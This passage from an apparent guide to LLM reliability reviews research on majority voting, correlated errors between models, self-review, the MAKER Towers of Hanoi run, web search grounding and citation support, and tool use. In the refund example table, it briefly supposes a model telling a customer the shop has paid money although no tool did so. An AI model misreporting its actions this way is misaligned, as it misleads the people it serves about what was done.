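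These models are weak, and when a model's most probable answer is usually wrong, the arithmetic of voting implies that more votes will lower its accuracy on most questions. A stronger model would lose accuracy on fewer questions. Still, the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy always improves with more votes can be true only of average accuracy across questions.

### Why different models also fail together

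An operator could instead poll several models from different companies. This helps less than it would if the models erred independently, because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match a third of the time, but the models matched substantially more often. One pair of related Llama models matched 97% of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so it may grow as models improve.

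In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. This is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the models collectively know the answers, because if the questions have four options, 15 random guessers would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

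Question format matters for the same reason. If every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found almost no such questions in the multiple-choice version of GPQA, but found some when models had to write their own answers to the same material.

Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

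Correlation reduces the value of each extra vote. If *n* votes all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average is about as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. With nine votes and a correlation of 0.44, this comes to two. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, did carry only about two votes' worth of independent information.

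Gorbett and colleagues themselves studied the case of two models that judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When two models each accept 10% of false claims, the share accepted by both is 1% if their errors are independent and 4.2% if the errors have a correlation of 0.36. In tests of 15 open-weight models, small classifiers trained on each model's internal activations judged whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims accepted by both fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly with another type of classifier. An operator choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

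Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two statements, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each label both statements true, they share an error. But a model that labels only the false statement true doesn't contradict itself, so this check misses consistent mistakes.

When answers disagree, treating the disagreement as a sign of possible error can work better than taking a majority vote. On one GSM8K problem in *Redefining the Pareto Frontier with AWX* (2026), Gemma 4 and Nova Pro both answered 42,000, while Llama 4 Maverick gave the correct answer, 168,000. A majority vote would have chosen 42,000. Because the three models disagreed, the system passed the problem to a stronger model, which answered correctly. If Llama had also answered 42,000, the system would have accepted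 that answer.

### Whether agreement predicts correctness

Many systems treat agreement as a measure of confidence. To test how far that is justified, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked 26 open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of the questions, while three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on at least 96%.

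| Model | Temperature | Consistent answers | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 53% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 11% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 99% | 71% |

These results are for general-knowledge questions. The two larger models answered nearly every question consistently, so consistency is almost no help in telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave a consistent wrong answer to 18% of all the questions. Llama 3 8B's answers rarely agreed at temperature 1, but when they did, they were more likely to be right. That was not true of every small model. On medical questions, BioMistral-7B was consistent on 75% at a temperature of 0.3, but only about a third of those answers were right. In most of these tests the models could write only three tokens, so they chose an option without working through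 the question first.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. Higher agreement was correlated with the majority being right in every test, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was most misleading for the largest model. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of the GPQA trials, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those trials. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning first, the majority was wrong in 28% of such trials.

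GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so newer models may do better. A smaller check drew ten answers to each of 48 questions. When agreement was high, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time. Of 14 questions that both Sonnet and GPT-4.1 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten, compared with about five expected by chance. Ding notes that some GPQA questions may have a faulty answer key, which would make shared errors look more common than they are.

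Agreement is more reliable for saving computing time. Ding could use 60% fewer draws on average, without raising the error rate, by stopping as soon as the answers agreed. This works because further draws seldom change the majority answer, whether it is right or wrong.

### Asking the model to review its answer

Another remedy is self-review, in which the model checks its own answer for mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, because the review led it to abandon many right answers.

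Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-review, but some had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With the answer key, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues also compared voting with a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 that read one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, the debate scored 83.0% and a simple vote scored 88.2%.

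Later experiments suggest that models often can fix a mistake but don't. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with the same error either in their own output or as someone else's. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), 14 open models failed to correct the error in their own output 64.5% of the time on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut this rate by 89.3%, to about 7%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that several open models corrected errors planted in the middle of their reasoning, including some models with no training in reasoning at length.

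Reasoning models already do some of this checking before they answer, which leaves less for a separate review to find. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, mostly with better results than Huang's group. One of the tasks, SAT, asks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions, which can be very hard to find but is easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE consists of expert-level questions. The last two columns of the table give the share of all questions on which the review changed the outcome.

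| Model and task | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (open answers) | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE (multiple choice) | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

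Self-review helped most when the model could check an answer against explicit conditions. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so its review may have been little more than a second guess. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-review with a vote that used the same amount of computing, so some of the gains may come from the extra computing.

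More reviewing is not always better. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy when small models, including reasoning models, tried to correct themselves, though harder problems may cause both. A model does better when an outside source tells it where its error is, as *AhaPro* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work, but it is then relying on an external check.

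### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without a mistake. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model working alone that made one error per 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning.

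MAKER made a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that determined the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call.

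For each move, the system collected replies until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were more likely to contain errors. The format check also rejected positions in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, so the system relied on checks as well as voting.

If each reply is right with probability *p* and all wrong replies are identical, which is the worst case, a lead of *k* votes selects the right move with probability

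1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Raising the chance of getting a single move right to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. With *p* = 0.999, that chance is about 35% if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and 99.9% if it must lead by three. Increasing the required lead by one vote allows roughly a thousand times as many moves at the same risk, so the number of votes per move grows very slowly with the length of the task.

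Voting would have been impractical with longer replies. At the same error rate, a reply with 10,000 moves would be entirely correct only about once in 22,000 attempts, and two flawed replies would rarely match.

The run needed at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Beforehand, Meyerson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can list the same moves almost instantly, but they chose the puzzle to test whether a model could carry out a very long task.

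Several features of the puzzle made the result possible. The strategy was known in advance, every move had exactly one right answer, and a short description of the position contained everything the model needed. Because the researchers knew the correct moves, they could measure the error rate beforehand. Most importantly, the errors were rare and mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs.

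Even so, one move needed 18 votes. Some replies misread which disk was on top of a peg and made an illegal move. In the samples that Meyerson and colleagues published, two wrong replies made the same illegal move but wrote down different positions afterwards. The system therefore counted them as different answers, and the vote was less close than it would have been if they had matched.

The paper suggests that such systems could solve problems "at the level of organizations and societies". *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, more modestly calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan". As a first step beyond following a known plan, the researchers had the model itself split multiplication problems into parts. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit test problems and 95% of the six-digit ones.

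Splitting a task doesn't help with a step that the model usually gets wrong. In the quality-control tasks described earlier, for example, a vote would nearly always have selected GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers, because the model repeated them on almost every attempt.

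## Grounding answers in search results

A search engine may find a fact that a model never learned and that voting therefore cannot supply, such as a birthday that appears only in one obituary. Grounding means basing an answer on documents retrieved for the question instead of on the model's memory. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. Software searches a company's files or the web for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt.

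Search helps a great deal with recent and obscure facts, and much less with facts that models learned in training. It also adds several steps between the question and the answer, any of which can fail.

### Six steps from question to citation

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), a study of when models decide to search, gives the example of a question about New Delhi's bullion market on 18 November 2025. The user wants to know which precious metal became Rs 3,900 cheaper per 10 grams that day. A model trained before that date cannot have read the answer, but it might still guess gold, because Indian dealers usually quote gold per 10 grams and silver per kilogram.

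| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | The conversation and the operator's instructions | A search request or a direct answer | The model guesses and does not search |
| Writing the query | The conversation and any earlier results | A few search terms | The query leaves out the date or the city |
| Ranking | The query | A short, ordered list of pages | The market report is missing from the list |
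| Reading | The pages, or extracts from them | The relevant facts | The model takes a price from the wrong day |
| Answering | The question, those facts and the model's memory | A reply | The model adds a reason for the fall that no page gives |
| Citing | The reply and the page addresses | Links next to the claims | The link leads to a page about prices in Mumbai |

A search engine does the ranking. The language model usually does everything else.

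### Deciding whether to search

Models differ widely in how often they search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users (*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, 2026). GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

Operators' instructions account for some of this, since they often tell a model when to use its tools. Amani and colleagues tested their effect by swapping instructions among three OpenAI models, using copies that others had reverse-engineered. With its own instructions, o4-mini ran searches for 634 prompts, and with GPT-5.3-chat's instructions it did so for 478. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for only 140 prompts with those same instructions, so most of the gap between the two comes from the models themselves.

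A model may search often and still not search when it needs to. Pathirage and Srijomkwan wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models had almost certainly not seen in training, and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions, 39 in all, and got 38 of them right. Of the other 152, it got 42 right and 20 wrong, and for 90 it chose "not enough information", although it could have searched.

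The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. When a news question contained a hint such as "2025" or "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98% to 99% of the time. Without such a hint, they searched 77% to 82% of the time, and Mistral Small's rate fell from 34% to 2%. A model is therefore less likely to search if the user leaves the date out of the question about the metal. More than half of the news questions contained a hint, but only one of the familiar questions did, so the two models' selectivity about when to search is partly a reaction to particular words.

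The study was small, asked each question once, and did not give all the models the same instructions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but their software could not reliably detect when those two had searched.

### Finding the right page

Once the model decides to search, it condenses the conversation into a query. In the example, the query might be "gold silver price fall Delhi 18 November 2025". Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. ChatGPT averaged 3.1 queries per prompt, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek 2.6 and Claude 1.8. Later queries tended to be more specific, because the models added dates, places and names.

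Searches return short lists, which averaged 14 pages per query for ChatGPT, nine for Claude and Grok, and five for DeepSeek. The sites listed also differ by company. Reddit and YouTube supplied more of the results than any other site for ChatGPT and Grok, but neither appeared in Claude's results. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from the others. Some of this variation may reflect what each company's users ask about, but Amani and colleagues also found marked differences when every model received the same prompts.

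Finding the right page is often the weakest step. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI tested six models with search tools for two weeks in February 2026, using questions about each day's BBC News reports in six languages. According to their paper, *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, the four best models answered between 90% and 96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Failure to retrieve a suitable page caused 38.8% of the errors. In another 32.7%, the model found a page on the right topic that did not answer the question. For example, a search for today's gold price might return a report on yesterday's.

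These scores are probably higher than the accuracy users would get. Accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points when the models had to answer without a list of options. Gemini 3 Flash, which came first with 95.6%, had also written the questions. Every model did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79.3%, and often cited English pages for Hindi questions.

Search does not reliably correct a mistake in the question either. The researchers changed one detail in each question to make it false and added the option "insufficient information to answer". Grok 4 correctly chose this option 70% of the time and GPT-5 19%, barely more than the 17% expected from guessing among six options.

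### What a citation supports

After reading the pages, the model writes an answer that may mix their contents with its own memory. Amani and colleagues broke such answers into individual claims and had other models check whether any retrieved page supported each one. People repeated a sample of these checks and agreed with the models' results in 93% of cases.

The citation directly after a claim supported it in about 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the platform. A link elsewhere in the answer supported some other claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the model had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% were not supported by any retrieved page and probably came from the model's memory.

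Suppose a model answers "Gold fell by Rs 3,900 as the dollar strengthened" and cites one link. The linked report might confirm the price but not mention the dollar. The claim about the dollar could still be true, but the link doesn't support it. Unsupported claims were less accurate on average. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

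Completely invented links were rare, at 1% to 2% of those cited. A reader is much more likely to find a link to a real page that does not support the sentence citing it, which is harder to notice because the link works.

A page that supports a claim can also be wrong. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) checked the news and information sites that three models retrieved against ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades publishers. For simple factual questions, 77% of GPT-5.4's sources had a high rating, compared with 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But GPT-5.4 used only 802 different sites, while the other two used about 5,000 or more. The ratings cover only Western publishers, so they are little help in judging, for example, a report on the Delhi bullion market.

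The choice of sources matters most on topics where false claims are common. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested four assistants on 100 claims about five such topics. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, and GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. Amani and colleagues report that models prefer to cite "authoritative" sites, but they measured authority with the Tranco list, which ranks sites by popularity and so can place an unreliable site above a specialist's accurate page.

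Citations let readers check an answer, but they may also make checking seem unnecessary. Ceron and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people trusted a response more when web search was present. Amani and colleagues found that the adjacent link supported fewer than half of the claims they examined. A link alone therefore does not justify the extra trust, and a reader has to open the page and find the claim.

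### Accuracy with and without search

The clearest early evidence for search comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI used a benchmark called LongFact to ask its models for long answers about broad concepts and about specific objects such as people or places. It used another, FActScore, to ask for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model then listed the factual claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. The table gives the percentage of claims that were wrong.

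| Model | Concepts, no browsing | Concepts, browsing | Objects, no browsing | Objects, browsing | Biographies, no browsing | Biographies, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 37.7 | 5.1 |

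Browsing made the largest difference for biographies. OpenAI found that about one in twenty of o4-mini's biographical claims were wrong with browsing, compared with more than a third without it. For broad concepts, the differences were small, and o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing.

Later studies found effects ranging from a large gain to a loss. In the next table, the news questions come from Pathirage and Srijomkwan. The everyday questions come from Ceron and colleagues, who took them from real conversations with chatbots and scored the answers with an automatic fact-checker. The last four rows come from a test by Amani and colleagues and cover only the prompts for which each model chose to search. Amani and colleagues then reran those prompts with search disabled.

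| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, share correct | GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% |
| | Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% |
| Everyday factual questions, score from 0 to 1 | GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Prompts the model searched for, factuality out of 5 | GPT-5.3-chat | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| | Grok-4.3 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
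| | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

On the everyday questions, only Gemini's gain was statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues tested only for improvement, so their analysis cannot show whether Claude's small drop was due to chance. The scores out of 5 are rough, because the models that assigned them came within one point of human raters' scores only 67% to 77% of the time.

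In one small experiment, search made models' estimates worse overall. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. It used 25 questions from each of four datasets and allowed up to five searches per question. The estimate made with search was better than the one made without it in only 39.8% of comparisons. Search raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but this could have been chance.

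### Why the results differ

Search probably helps when the model does not already know the answer. Suppose search leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and the model always follows what it finds. A model that could answer 5% of a set of questions from memory would then improve to 90% with search, while one that could already answer 95% would drop to 90%.

This fits most of the evidence. No model could have memorised the November news. Biographies contain many dates and places that appear in few documents, like the birthdays that models have to guess. The everyday questions date from 2023 to 2025 and include "When was the first child labor law passed?", which a model from 2026 can probably answer from memory.

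A model should search only when its memory is likely to fail. GPT-5.3-chat searched on just 14% of the prompts from Amani and colleagues and gained 0.69 points on those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 83% and lost 0.12, perhaps because it looked up many things it could have answered from memory. But Grok-4.3 searched on 77% and still gained 0.51, so the quality of the search engine and how well the model reads the results must matter too.

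Answer length explains less. Long answers contain more claims that could be wrong, but OpenAI asked for long answers in all three of its tests and found a large effect mainly for biographies. Whether the web contains the exact answer matters more. Hobor and colleagues calculated their statistics from raw data, and published sources don't contain the figures in that form. A model that searches for the percentage of extremely conscientious Germans may find a survey that uses a different definition and copy its number. This could explain why search did harm, though the experiment did not test it.

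Weak models may also gain more than strong ones. On the everyday questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored lowest without search and gained the most from it. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave search results to five Qwen3 models that had to spot false statements in a text. The weaker models improved more than the stronger ones, but even with search they could still do worse than the best models did without it.

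However, a weak model has more errors to remove. In OpenAI's biographies, browsing cut error rates by almost equal proportions, 76% for o3 and 73% for the much more accurate gpt-5-thinking. Hobor and colleagues found that search harmed Claude Sonnet but not GPT-5.2, although Sonnet was not clearly the more accurate of the two without it. In their main test without search, at the same low reasoning effort, Sonnet's median error was 80% of the true value and GPT-5.2's was 71%. These results don't clearly support their argument that search disrupts models that are already accurate.

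The grading may make search look better than it is. OpenAI checked claims with a model that used the web, as did Ceron and colleagues. If a false statement is common online, the answering model and the checking model may both find it, and the error will then count as correct. When the answering model doesn't search, the two are less likely to rely on the same page.

### Searching for an answer or confirming a guess

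An agent that suspects the answer is gold can search for "gold price fall Delhi" to confirm it, while an agent with no idea has to follow clues from one page to the next. Both can earn the same benchmark score, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes several experiments that try to distinguish them.

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to require long searches. Six models tried each question four times without any tools. On average, they found the answer to 26.1% of the questions at least once. MiniMax M2.5 found 44.5%, so it could have answered many of the questions without searching.

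The researchers then let the models search a fixed library of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers. The average score fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 dropped to 8.0%. Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool. The researchers treat this as a failure, since a good agent should keep a plausible answer when a search turns up nothing useful. That is too harsh on a model that dropped its guess for lack of evidence, as a careful researcher might. The score counts abstentions and wrong answers alike, so it does not show how many models did this. The library also contained documents that were misleadingly similar to the right ones, so this was a harder test than an ordinary failed search.

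In the search records of every model studied, more than half of the queries contained a key idea that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning instead of in a retrieved page. This share rose above 60% later in the search. Starting from a guess is often sensible, but the models also often failed to use good evidence, which is more worrying. After a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

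To prevent models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each depends on a little-known fact from the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a typical drop of 25 to 40 points, but the scores it lists imply drops of 14 to 36.

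The new questions do not seem harder to research. People using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp by 68.0% to 51.4% but lost to it on the new questions by 33.9% to 37.6%. Someone who relies on an older benchmark to choose a model for researching recent events could therefore pick the wrong one.

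Even so, search raised the share of questions answered correctly from almost none to between a quarter and a half. The experiments show that memory inflates search agents' scores, but the agents can also find facts they have never seen.

### Search in long engineering tasks

Many people use agents to build things rather than look up facts. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether search helps with 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft, each with a time limit of 4 to 18 hours. Five models attempted every task eight times with search and eight times without. Search changed the average reward by 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018), on a scale where 1 is the estimated best achievable result.

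The agents had used search in only 13% of the attempts where it was available, so this result measures the effect of offering search more than the effect of using it. In a second experiment, Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research earlier work before writing any code. The agents searched in 79 of 80 attempts on five tasks. Their average reward matched that of agents with equivalent instructions but no web access, with an interval for the difference from −0.035 to 0.035.

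The agents often already knew the relevant methods. Cole and colleagues traced 180 ideas from retrieved pages into finished work and found that the same model had also used 132 of them in attempts without search. The web was more useful for small technical details. One agent had already planned a faster program for a graphics chip and needed only the exact syntax of an instruction. It had a working version nine minutes after looking it up.

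Among 363 attempts that used the web, retrieved material changed the finished work in 110. Reviewers judged that it helped in 72 of these and harmed none, though in three other attempts the agents lost at least two hours on ideas from the web that they later abandoned.

The benchmark's design made this result somewhat more likely. Cole and colleagues accepted only tasks that required substantial engineering beyond published methods, and they did not let agents download code or data. Search could help more in ordinary programming, where a suitable library may already exist. But the experiment shows that when the hard part of a task is applying a known method, finding a description of that method is not enough to solve the task.

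### The variation that search adds

Search also makes answers harder to repeat. Even a deterministic server returns the same text only for the same input, and the retrieved pages are part of the input. If a newspaper edits its report or the search engine reorders its results, the model receives different input and may answer differently.

The model's own randomness can have the same effect. If the model generates the query "gold price Delhi" on one run and "bullion market 18 November" on another, the search engine may return different pages, giving the two runs different evidence. Small differences in the user's wording, such as a missing date, can also determine whether the model searches at all.

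How a user accesses a model can also change the result. In the data from Amani and colleagues, Grok cited 1.8% of the pages it retrieved in the consumer app and 25.5% through the API. The prompts and probably the model versions differed too, but the gap suggests that a test of one product may not apply to another from the same company.

Sometimes the correct answer changes over time. One of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions asked when a share had reached its highest price in the past year. The expected answer was right on the day the article appeared but could be wrong a week later. A model that searched later and found a newer high would lose a point for a correct answer.

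A search restricted to pages published before a certain date can still return later information. Cole and colleagues asked a model to forecast the outcomes of 150 events that had already happened, using search results that were supposed to date from before each event. When the search filtered pages by publication date, the model beat the prices on a prediction market because the results included later information. When it used stored copies of pages from the time, it only matched the market.

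OWE-Bench gives every agent a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026. Searching this copy does not fully recreate a search on that day, because the ranking slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent afterwards, and a few of the test searches returned material that was published later or could not be dated.

An operator who needs to reproduce an answer can store the search queries and retrieved pages along with the model's settings. A server that always gives the same output for the same input can then regenerate the same text. The stored pages remain useful indefinitely for a question about the price on a fixed date, such as 18 November 2025, but if the question is about today's price, the regenerated answer will probably be wrong by tomorrow.

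## Handing steps to software that executes them

A model can find the price of a lamp by searching, but working out the refund for a customer who returns two lamps also takes arithmetic. The model can hand that step to a calculator, a database or a code interpreter, which runs code the model has written. This removes the model's own errors from that step, but the model still chooses when to call a tool, what to send it and what to tell the user about the result.

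### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an online shop how much they will get back for two of the three lamps in order 4471. The order record lists the lamps at $24.50 each with a 10% discount, plus $6 for delivery, which the shop doesn't refund. The customer should get 2 × 24.50 × 0.9, or $44.10.

| Step | Carried out by | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Model | It guesses the price and looks nothing up |
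| Entering the order number | Model | It writes 4417 |
| Looking up the order | Database | The record itself is out of date |
| Writing the calculation | Model | It enters three lamps or leaves out the discount |
| Calculating | Calculator | Practically none |
| Reading the result | Model | It copies $41.40 |
| Reporting to the customer | Model | It says the shop has paid the money, though no tool has done so |

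Every step that the model carries out remains probabilistic. If it enters three lamps, nothing about the result, $66.15, shows that it is wrong.

The software's results are repeatable only while everything they depend on stays the same. A database gives a different answer after someone changes the record, and a program that reads the clock or draws random numbers can give different results from one run to the next. Repeatable results can also be wrong. Python's standard rounding function always rounds 2.675 to 2.67 instead of 2.68, because the computer stores a number slightly below 2.675.

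Tool calls also introduce errors of their own. Suppose a model gets a multiplication wrong 10% of the time. With a calculator, it enters a wrong number 1% of the time and misreports the result another 1%, so its error rate falls to about 2%. A calculator wouldn't reduce errors on 2 + 2, which the model almost never gets wrong.

Developers can move more of the work from the model into ordinary code. If a refund tool takes only an order number and a quantity, then looks up the price and applies the shop's rules, the model can't leave out a discount. But someone has to write those rules in advance, and the model can still enter the wrong quantity.

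### What running code adds

Researchers began handing over steps this way in the early 2020s. In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced PAL (program-aided language models). The model wrote its solution to a word problem as a Python program, and an interpreter ran it to get the answer. In 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer, a model that inserts calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text. For training, they kept only the calls whose results helped the model predict the words that followed.

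In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 arithmetic problems, such as finding the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. Without tools, six of the models got about 86% of the problems right on average, with scores ranging from 66% for Qwen3-30B to 94% for GPT-5.4-nano. With a working Python interpreter, the average was 99.8%. This is close to the best case for a tool, because each problem was a single calculation that the model could copy from the question.

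On harder tasks, the gains are large, but their cause is less clear. *Era by Eon* (2026) includes 27 questions that a model can answer only by computing something from a company's data. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 |

Each model ran only once per question, and the two conditions used different agent programs, so code may not account for the whole difference. An interpreter helps only a model that can find the right data and write a working program, which may be why DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nothing.

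*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of 100 research-level mathematics questions, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 without an interpreter and 90 with an interpreter and a higher reasoning effort. In the first run, the model gave no answer to 16 questions, often after using up its token budget on repeated web searches. It was right on 81% of the questions it answered, so part of the later gain came from finishing more questions.

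Code can also improve answers that are already valid. *The Endless Exam* (2026) asks models to construct mathematical objects, such as arrangements of points, and scores the quality of each construction. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid construction for all 69 problems without tools. With code and web access, its overall score rose from 91.90 to 143.16. The model matched the best published result on 29 of the 30 problems that had one, but surpassed none.

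### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

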